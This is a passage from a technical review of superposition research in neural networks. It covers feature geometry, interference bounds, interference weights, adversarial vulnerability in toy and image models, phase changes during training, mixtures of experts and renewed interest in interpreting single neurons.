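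The model also uses the curve, since replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the dot product between the two large just before the end of the line. If the count and the width were each a single number, the dot product would only multiply them, and the result wouldn't indicate that the limit is near. The shape of the curve therefore depends on what the model has to compute as well as on how much it has to store.

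### Eigenspaces

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes feature geometry without starting from a list of shapes. Its main tool is the matrix F = WWᵀ. For any unit vector, F gives the sum of the features' squared overlaps with that vector.

They illustrate this with rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as an opposed pair on a line perpendicular to the plane. The sum is 3/2 for every direction in the plane and 2 along the line. These are the eigenvalues of F, and the plane and the line are the corresponding eigenspaces. A feature that lies entirely in one eigenspace has a dimensionality equal to its squared length divided by the eigenvalue, which gives the familiar 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair.

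Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the features' dimensionalities add up to the full number of dimensions, each feature must lie in a single eigenspace, and features that share an eigenspace are spread evenly within it. The result builds on the perpendicular blocks described by Scherlis and colleagues and covers all the shapes found in 2022.

They also trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and the total came close to its maximum throughout. Random directions would reach about 99 per cent of the maximum in 16 dimensions but only about two thirds in 512, so the result is informative mainly for the wider networks.

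The theory could help describe large models, but Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed the condition about the total only in toy models. They also distinguish incidental interference, between unrelated features that share space for efficiency, from structural interference, between features that share space because they are related. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from F alone, because a triangle of unrelated features has the same eigenvalues as a triangle of features for rock, paper and scissors.

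### Artefact or limiting case

The regular shapes found in 2022 could be an artefact of using independent, equal features. They could also be a limiting case of a theory that still holds. In that theory, training balances the benefit of storing features against the harm from interference, and the data determine how the features are arranged.

An experiment by Prieto and colleagues supports the second reading. They trained the network on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle and varied only the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposed pairs, and six is the fewest dimensions that can keep the pairs separate. With 12, the features were perpendicular. The circle and the pairs were therefore solutions to the same problem for different numbers of dimensions.

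The older mechanism was also still important with real words. In one 800-dimensional network, a linear readout was enough for 522 of the most common words, but another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

This broader theory is harder to test, however, because it allows for pairs, clusters, circles and perpendicular features. A convincing test would be to predict the overlaps between particular features in a large model from their frequencies and correlations. In the nearest existing result, from DINOv2, how often two latents were active together explained only 8 per cent of the variance in their overlap, and Fel and colleagues note that even this relationship might result from the method. The clustering that Li and colleagues found is much stronger, but it concerns large groups of latents rather than individual pairs.

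The specific shapes are therefore best treated as a product of the toy data. The trade-off behind them still applies in a more general form, but in large models researchers have so far used it only to explain geometry they had already observed. That explanation is also incomplete, because the character curve depends on later computation, which the original toy model left out.

### One direction per feature

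In Anthropic's 2024 update, Olah wrote that the 2022 paper had confused having one direction per feature with the more important property that features add and scale. Most interpretability methods need little change if some features have several dimensions, but researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as what a weight means, if features do not add and scale.

A circle can represent both a feature's meaning and its strength. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along a ray makes the feature stronger without changing its meaning, while moving around the circle changes the meaning. The weekday feature in GPT-2 has roughly this form. Its radius varies with intensity, and the whole shape resembles a cone. A probe for "Tuesday" can still use a single direction, but no small set of directions is obviously the right one for describing the whole circle.

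Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. In their revised superposition hypothesis, activations are sums of many sparse features, each with its own low-dimensional subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the others. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every subspace is a line.

Fel and colleagues question whether scaling a direction always strengthens its concept. They propose that an activation is a sum of several mixtures, each of a few landmarks. For example, one mixture could include rabbit as a landmark among animals, and another could include brown among colours. Moving towards a landmark would strengthen a concept at first, but moving too far in the same direction would leave the region where activations have a meaning. This is still a hypothesis, based on a vision model.

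Treating each feature as one direction therefore remains a useful approximation, and the weekday results suggest that it may even work for some apparent exceptions. The character count is a clearer exception. Shi and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show how common such features are.

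## Interference between features in large models

Overlapping features interfere with one another's readouts, whatever their geometric arrangement. Researchers can calculate this interference exactly in toy models. In large models, they have had to estimate it or infer it from the models' loss, weights and responses to adversarial inputs.

### The size of the noise

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random feature directions typically overlap by about 1/64. By the estimate in the first section, 100 other features present at strength 1 add noise of about √100/64, or 0.16, to a readout. This looks small next to a signal of 1.

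Interference matters more when there are many features to read. Suppose the model stores a million features, of which 100 are present, and treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. This threshold is 3.2 times the typical noise, and random noise exceeds it about 7 times in 10,000, so about 700 absent features would seem to be present. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would leave about one false detection but would miss about five of the 100 real features.

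The figure of 100 is an illustration. Dictionaries for large models have used from 32 to almost 300 active latents per token, and the number depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary.

A better arrangement of the features could not reduce the average overlap by much. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, added up over all ordered pairs of different features, come to at least

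n(n − m)/m.

The dot products between n unit-length feature directions in m dimensions form an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at n²/m, when m eigenvalues equal n/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least n²/m − n. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible arrangement has only 0.4 per cent less squared overlap than random directions. With twice as many features as dimensions, it has about half as much.

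The bound assumes that every direction has length 1, and it counts all pairs equally. A network can still have more overlap between some pairs of features than others. Overlap does little harm when the features rarely occur together, or when it is negative and a ReLU removes its effect. It can help when the features are correlated.

### Every input or a typical input

The estimate of 0.16 relies on random signs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked for a stronger guarantee: a fixed linear readout that recovers every feature to within an error ε on every input with at most k features present. They proved that the width must grow at least in proportion to

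(k²/log k) · log(n/k),

and that a width proportional to k² log n is enough. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(n/k). Ten times as many active features therefore require close to 100 times the width with a linear readout, but only about ten times with a nonlinear one. In both cases the total number of features matters only through its logarithm, so a layer can still store exponentially many.

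The width m has to grow as k² because of the worst case, in which all k features in an input push a readout in the same direction. To keep their total below ε, each overlap must be below ε/k, and overlaps are around 1/√m. Garg and colleagues showed that no linear scheme avoids this. If the layer is too narrow, some readout has at least 2k features that each interfere with it by more than ε/k. At least k of these have the same sign, so an input containing exactly k of them pushes the total interference above ε. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not help much.

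Typical inputs are much easier. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considered random directions and a set of k active features chosen independently of them. Without other noise, every readout is within ε of its correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least

(2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ).

For 100 active features out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a probability of 99 per cent, the width is about 15,000 dimensions. It grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, instead of k². Shi and colleagues observe that bounds that seem to conflict often rest on different assumptions. These two differ in whether someone who knows the feature directions may choose the input, which is also the difference between ordinary and adversarial inputs.

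Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction it uses to read it. Suppose it writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These overlap by 0.6, but reading "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25) recovers both exactly. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction, so the overlaps between dictionary directions from the previous section do not measure it directly. However, if the reading and writing vectors all have lengths close to 1, accurate readouts require each feature's two directions to nearly coincide and different features to be nearly perpendicular.

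### Interference and the loss of language models

Interference might help explain why larger language models have lower losses. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some more common than others, and varied its width. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay left many rare features unrepresented, while a reversed version pushed every feature's vector towards length 1.

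With little superposition, most of the loss came from dropped features, so the effect of extra width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, for three quite different distributions of feature frequency. It fell faster than 1/m when a few features were far more common than the rest. If only feature j is present, at strength 1, the output for feature i wrongly receives wᵢ·wⱼ, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the vectors representing the two features. The squared error, (wᵢ·wⱼ)², averages about 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias and the ReLU reduce this error but do not change how it scales. The argument is heuristic, since Liu and colleagues did not solve the model.

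"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction is the token's row in the output head, the table of weights that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. On four collections of text, the part of the models' loss that depends on width fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

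These powers are close to the predicted value of 1, but the overlap measurement adds little support, because random rows would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens are a crude substitute for features such as "this text is French". The output head is also only the last step of the model, and interference between features in the middle layers could behave differently.

Another problem with the loss measurement is that wider models usually have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' processing contributes to the loss, and suggest that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. A stronger test would change the overlap between features in a language model while keeping the model's size fixed.

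### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reinterpreted the 2022 toy model as a circuit that copies its input. Combining its two steps gives

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each entry of the matrix WᵀW is the effective weight from one feature to another. An ideal copying circuit would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With three features at 120 degrees to one another, every entry off the diagonal is −0.5. An analyst who identified all three features correctly would still find that each inhibits the other two, although nothing in the data connects them. Olah and colleagues call such spurious connections interference weights.

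Researchers trained a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared the weights from latents to output tokens in two one-layer language models. The similarity suggests that real models have interference weights too, though the evidence is a resemblance between plots.

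Ignoring small weights would not solve the problem, because for the base64 latent in the language model, the weights that make sense overlap in size with those that don't. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model with a more complicated circuit.

They considered two principled ways to identify interference weights. One is to give every feature its own dimension, retrain the connections, and compare the new weights with the originals. The other is to remove each weight and check whether the loss rises. The two methods can give different answers when features are correlated. In Prieto and colleagues' network of words, for example, the connection from "December" to "Christmas" improves the reconstruction, so removing it would raise the loss. But the connection would be unnecessary in a network with a dimension for every word.

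Both methods also take far too much computation for a large model, because the number of possible connections is the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried rules that need less computation, such as keeping the weights with the largest average effect. These rules looked promising in the toy model when the researchers judged them by how much of the useful effect on the loss they kept, rather than by how many real weights they found.

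Interference weights matter less when researchers explain a model's output on a single input, because they only have to consider the features active on that input. Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced a particular output, largely for this reason. An analysis of the whole network has to interpret the weights for all inputs at once, so it includes every spurious connection. Olah and colleagues therefore wrote that whether interference weights can be ignored may be "the pivotal question" in whether such an analysis is possible.

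They thought it quite likely that alignment research could ignore these weights, since training does not favour them, but were not fully convinced. The weights are still part of the model and can affect its behaviour on unusual inputs. They also described the note as preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in its claims.

### Attacks on toy models

In the toy model, an attacker can create an adversarial example by slightly changing many features that overlap the one under attack. If all directions have length 1, and we ignore the bias and the ReLU, changing each input xⱼ by δⱼ changes the readout of feature i by

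Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)δⱼ.

For a fixed total size of δ, the most effective attack changes each input in proportion to its overlap with feature i. The squared effect is then proportional to Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², which is 1 divided by the feature's dimensionality. This sum is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 2 for a feature in an opposed pair, and at least 5 on average when there are five features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks, where vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there were already convincing explanations that did not involve it.

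Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a more standard attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for an unexplained dip when the features formed opposed pairs. They also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. The networks were often more robust than expected from that number alone, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well.

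The toy model reconstructs its input, whereas most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers. For *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues therefore built a small classifier. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could recalculate this answer after an attack, and so distinguish real errors from attacks that had changed the correct answer.

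The network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. The best attack for turning class j into class k changes each piece of evidence in proportion to its direction's overlap with wₖ − wⱼ, the difference between the two class directions. A standard search found attacks that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Much of this agreement is expected, because the search follows the gradient, and in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the margin between the two classes.

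The controls are more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left its evidence unchanged. They also varied the number of classes and dimensions separately, and measured how often the network was still right under attack:

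| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone cannot explain this, since the network was far more robust with ten classes in five dimensions (87.2 per cent) than with eight classes in two dimensions (11.1 per cent).

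Superposition could also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the evidence was independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained transformers that classify images (vision transformers), with a narrow layer just before the output. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this layer had between two and ten dimensions. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. The researchers tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted these changes.

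The correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other kinds of image network showed the same trend. Interference in the last layer therefore shapes attacks even when many nonlinear layers separate it from the pixels.

But making the layer wider hardly made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust. Accuracy under attack was 11.5 per cent with two dimensions and 13.8 per cent with ten, while accuracy on clean images rose from 58 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images also improved with width, so Stevinson and colleagues take the attack results as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. Reducing superposition among the classes changed the pattern of the attacks but did not prevent them. Other weaknesses, possibly including superposition in earlier layers,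 were enough for the attacks to succeed.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks without a narrow layer. Strong weight decay compressed the activations from 384 dimensions to effectively six, and the correlation rose to 0.79. With the weight decay used in their other experiments, the activations had 29 effective dimensions, more than enough for ten classes, and the correlation was only 0.14. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary.

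### Ordinary networks

Researchers cannot directly adjust superposition in an ordinary network, so they have mostly changed the network's robustness and looked for an effect on superposition. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active latents, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation. But robust networks may discard fine details of the image, which would simplify their activations regardless of how the features are arranged.

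Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but it could also occur because a dictionary trained on normal images needs more latents to describe unusual activations.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that conflict with a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activity, the effective number is

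F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active latents count as four features, but if one accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the others for 1 per cent each, they count as only about 1.2. The measure of superposition is this effective number of features, F, divided by the number of neurons. On toy models, it correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

The effect of adversarial training on superposition depended on the task and the size of the network. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should have reduced it in every case. On image tasks with two classes, the effective number of features as much as doubled, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60 per cent. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features,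 while some late layers ended up with four times as many.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defense, while one without spare capacity has to drop some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had a much harder task with 1,000 classes. But the two studies used different measures, and neither measured interference directly. A layer can use more features without more interference if it still has enough dimensions for them, or if the new features rarely occur together. The feature count also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

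The toy model's prediction that chosen inputs can exploit interference holds in small classifiers, and to some extent in image networks with a narrow final layer. Superposition plausibly contributes to adversarial examples in ordinary networks, but how much it contributes is unknown. The prediction that interference is mostly harmless on ordinary inputs remains largely untested in large models, because none of these studies measured how much false signal reaches a language model's features when it processes normal text. Measuring this would require both the features and the directions the model uses to read them, and current dictionaries do not reliably provide either.

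## Whether large models show the toy model's phase changes

Researchers use "phase change" for three claims about superposition. The first, illustrated by the two-feature phase diagram, is that a network abruptly changes how it stores a feature as the feature's frequency or importance varies. The second is that features form in sudden jumps during training. The third is that a whole network moves from one regime to another as it becomes wider or trains on more data.

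Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a feature could appear suddenly during training even if its representation in the finished network varied smoothly with its frequency. In large models, the evidence is strongest for jumps during training, where some features form abruptly and others gradually. The evidence for a change of regime is indirect, and the thresholds researchers have found for individual features may be artifacts of the dictionaries they used.

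### Wider networks

As Guo and colleagues widened their toy network of equal features, the share of features it stored grew smoothly to 1. They call this a phase transition because the share stays at exactly 1 beyond a critical width. The loss also falls faster with width beyond that point. The transition would be perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system.

Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width. Storing it causes interference, which shrinks as the network becomes wider but grows with the number of features stored. A narrow network therefore has a lower loss if it stores some features well than if it stores all of them badly, even if the features are interchangeable.

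Up to a constant factor, the critical width is E·ln(n/E), which is about 920 dimensions for a million features with 100 present at once, and about 1,600 for a billion features. Many large language models are several thousand dimensions wide, so by this estimate they are already past the transition. But if 1,000 features are present at once, the critical widths rise to about 6,900 and 13,800 dimensions. The true number present at once is unknown, and Guo and colleagues found that unequal frequencies raise the critical width further.

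Two results from language models fit this account. Above the critical width, the toy model's loss falls in inverse proportion to width, and Liu and colleagues found roughly the same relationship in open models. Guo and colleagues also point to an experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. The loss could not fall below a floor when the width was under a critical value that followed the same formula. Discarded features would explain the floor, but so could the fact that a narrow model can compute less. Neither result shows which features a model stores or drops.

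### Common and rare features

When features differed in frequency, narrow toy networks tended to store the most common ones first and add rarer ones as network width increased. Common features also got a larger share of the dimensions and less interference. Below the critical width, each feature was still usually either stored or left out, even though the total number stored grew smoothly with width.

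Language models show a similar contrast between common and rare features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to French text, while compound words such as "social security" shared neurons with many unrelated phrases. But these features differ in more than frequency, since two compound words never occur at the same position in a text. The comparison is also between different features, whereas the phase diagram describes what happens to one feature as its frequency changes.

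The clearest frequency threshold, found for latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, is a property of the dictionaries rather than the model. Testing for a threshold in language models themselves would require training several on texts that differ only in how often one invented topic occurs. Probes, which don't need a dictionary, could then measure how each model stores the topic.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reproduces superposition in a toy network, where two to four features share each dimension. It argues that real transformers do not appear to be under the same pressure to share dimensions, so the toy model's behavior may not matter for them. Part of its evidence is a method that uses the signs of selected coordinates to detect concepts separately. This is weak evidence against superposition, because features in superposition also have to remain readable, and the method allows two concepts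 to use the same coordinates.

### Storing examples or features

The 2022 toy models were trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. The data had 10,000 features, each present with probability 0.001, and every example was scaled to length 1. The network usually had two hidden dimensions.

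With a small dataset, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, so each example got 2/T of a dimension. The network had memorized the examples instead of learning the features. With a large dataset, the network stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

Between these regimes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean shape, and the loss on new examples rose before it fell again. This is a case of double descent, in which more data temporarily makes a model worse. In the original experiments, the intermediate regime ran from about 700 to about 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn replicated this sequence, but with boundaries at about 100 and 20,000 examples. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference.

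Jermyn also investigated what determines when a network starts learning features. Changing the weight decay made no difference. Networks began to learn each feature once it had appeared about ten times in the dataset, even though the features varied widely in rarity. The pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions.

Language models could plausibly store memorized text in superposition, because two passages never occur at the same position and so cannot interfere with each other. Henighan and colleagues left open whether their account applies to real models. If it does, a large model may not switch from storing examples to storing features at a single point. In one of Jermyn's runs, an example that appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000 replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. Training text also contains both repeated passages and common features, so a model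 could store both at once.

### Plateaus in a small network

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied jumps during training in a network with six features and two dimensions. Each input contained exactly one feature, which let them derive a formula for the loss. They found that regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Training slows near such a point, so the loss stays almost level until the network moves away.

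*Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition* reports 400 training runs in which the plateaus in the loss matched polygons that the researchers had already catalogued. Some runs passed through several polygons, for example from a square to a pentagon. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated complexity of the solution rose, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases".

The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent ways of changing the weights and biases that raise the loss. A pentagon ignores the sixth feature, so the two weights and the bias for that feature can vary over some range without affecting the loss. A hexagon fixes all three, which raises the coefficient by 3/2:

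| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The theory also predicts which solution the evidence favours after N training examples. It is the one with the lowest value of

N × loss + coefficient × ln N,

plus a constant that depends on the solution. If we ignore the constants, the hexagon's lower loss is worth about 2 units at N = 100, and its extra complexity costs about 7, so the pentagon wins. At N = 2,000, the figures are about 41 and 11, and the hexagon wins. With the constants included, the predicted switch is at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled solutions in proportion to how well the data supported them, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

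Chen and colleagues never saw ordinary training move from the pentagon solution to the hexagon. The two may be too far apart, or separated by a region of high loss. So even in this tiny network, the best solution can change as the data grow without a corresponding jump during training. The researchers propose that a jump during training does usually correspond to a change in the best solution that more data would produce. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two.

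*Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition* predicts that the polygons are specific to the toy model but the transitions are universal. A network that learned addition modulo 53 offers limited support. After memorizing its training examples, the network suddenly began to generalize, a change researchers call grokking. Bereska and colleagues found that its effective number of features dropped sharply at that point. But the local learning coefficient mostly fell smoothly during training, while in the toy model it rose in steps. Whether a change looks abrupt therefore depends partly on the measure, and solutions do not always become more complex as they improve.

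### Following features through pretraining

The developers of the Pythia language models released 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 of these checkpoints to follow features in the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of all 32 checkpoints from a single set of latents. Each latent has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

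Some features, mainly ones for particular tokens, already existed in the randomly initialized network. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. The loss had already fallen quickly by then, as the models learned how often individual tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that depend on a wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

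Elhage and colleagues had suspected that smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps. Ge and colleagues found both features that appeared abruptly and features that formed gradually, so jumps are at most part of the explanation. Late in training, their checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that formed over several thousand steps could seem to appear at once. The sparsity penalty may also exaggerate jumps, because it pushes a feature's direction towards zero length at checkpoints where the feature is weak.

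Ge and colleagues also summed the dimensionality of every latent. In the toy model, the total comes close to the number of dimensions. In the smaller Pythia model, it fell and then rose to about 70 per cent of that number. They suggest that the features present at the start were compressed to make room for new ones. This is the closest any of these studies came to observing superposition develop in a language model, but the total cannot be used to tell whether individual features jump between fractions such as 1/2 and 2/5. It may also depend on the dictionary, since the larger model, whose dictionary had only a third as many latents, had a lower percentage.

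A feature can be present before the model makes much use of it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) therefore measures the length of a latent's direction and also estimates how much setting the latent to zero would change the model's performance.

### Thresholds that may come from the dictionary

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report much sharper changes in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using exam questions from many subjects. They then applied it to earlier checkpoints and counted how many of its concepts were active. Fewer than 3 per cent were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 56 percentage points between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and exceeded 99 per cent by the end of training.

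Model size seemed to produce an even larger jump. Fewer than 5 per cent of the concepts were active in the model with 160 million parameters, compared with about 95 per cent in the one with 410 million. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to store these concepts.

The dictionary itself could produce such thresholds, because it allowed only one active latent per input. If a concept's latent has a value of 0.9 on some inputs and a competing latent has a value of 1, the concept counts as inactive. If the concept's value then rises gradually to 1.1, the concept becomes active on all of those inputs as soon as the value passes 1, even though nothing in the model has changed abruptly.

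Features can also change direction during training. Ge and colleagues found that most directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those afterwards, and that the directions then kept rotating slowly. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint could therefore miss a feature that an earlier checkpoint represented in a different direction. This might also explain why the share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, when Sawmya and colleagues suggest the features may have been reorganizing.

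The comparison across model sizes has a similar weakness. To use the same dictionary for every model, Sawmya and colleagues had to rotate each smaller model's activations to match those of the largest one as closely as possible. If the match was poor, a concept could seem to be missing from a model that represented it well. Because the dictionary had only 512 latents for 5,120 dimensions, the experiment could not measure superposition at any model size.

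Researchers can check such a threshold by changing the dictionary and seeing whether the threshold moves. Bereska and colleagues ran a related check on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. With a weak sparsity penalty, the effective number of features kept growing with the size of the dictionary, but with a stronger penalty it levelled off. To check a jump during training, researchers could train a new dictionary or probe at each checkpoint. If the jump remained, it would be much more likely to come from the model.

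### Mixtures of experts

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. These models divide a layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In an ordinary layer, a neuron devoted to a rare feature uses computation on every token, though it is seldom useful. A mixture of experts can skip that neuron when the feature is absent, so giving rare features their own neurons wastes less computation.

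Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in a version of the toy model. They compared an ordinary network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it stored per dimension. But the ordinary network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

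They also redrew the phase diagrams for two or three features. A single expert gave the familiar sharp borders, but with more experts the changes were mostly gradual. The mixtures had more capacity in this comparison, because each expert was as large as the whole ordinary network. Two experts of one dimension each, for example, can store two features without any sharing. The borders may therefore have faded partly because the networks were larger.

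When all features were equally important, every toy expert still used superposition, storing its features with substantial overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues call the experts "more monosemantic", but they mean that the features overlap less, not that each neuron responds to one feature.

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues identified no direct test of the 2022 prediction. The toy experiment supports the mechanism, but its networks only copy artificial features, and Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the results apply to real models. A test in a language model would also have to examine the experts and the residual stream separately. All the experts read from and write to the same stream, so features could overlap there even if every neuron in the experts responded to only one feature.

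## The return to single neurons in 2026

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. In 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons of large language models with newer tools and found most of them far easier to understand than earlier studies had. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, a co-author of *Zoom In*, made the broadest challenge in an October essay. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first. He calls this a working hypothesis.

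### Cats, cars and a V shape

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

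Feature visualization had produced whiskers and chrome for this neuron, which looked like good evidence for two separate triggers. In the new reading, this result came from the method. InceptionV1's training images contain many cats and dogs, so optimizing an image only for higher activation can push it towards animals and add details that aren't needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the optimization closer to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

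The V-shape reading also predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars, so researchers can check it on new images. This helps address the objection that any two things have something in common if one looks for long enough. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real common feature. The discussion of a LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, uses entropy as an example. Someone who lacked the concept might see a quantity rise in several seemingly unrelated situations, such as when two gases mix, and conclude that it must be polysemantic.

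Cammarata also withdraws the original interpretation of the circuit in which a car detector passes its signal to dog neurons, because no later neuron takes that combination as input. He knows of no other published example.

According to 高, the team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut its connections. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Both dogs and cars can fit that description, so the neurons send their signal to detectors for each. If that is right, the circuit never showed superposition. But this interpretation does not explain every polysemantic neuron. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that responded to "social security" and a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

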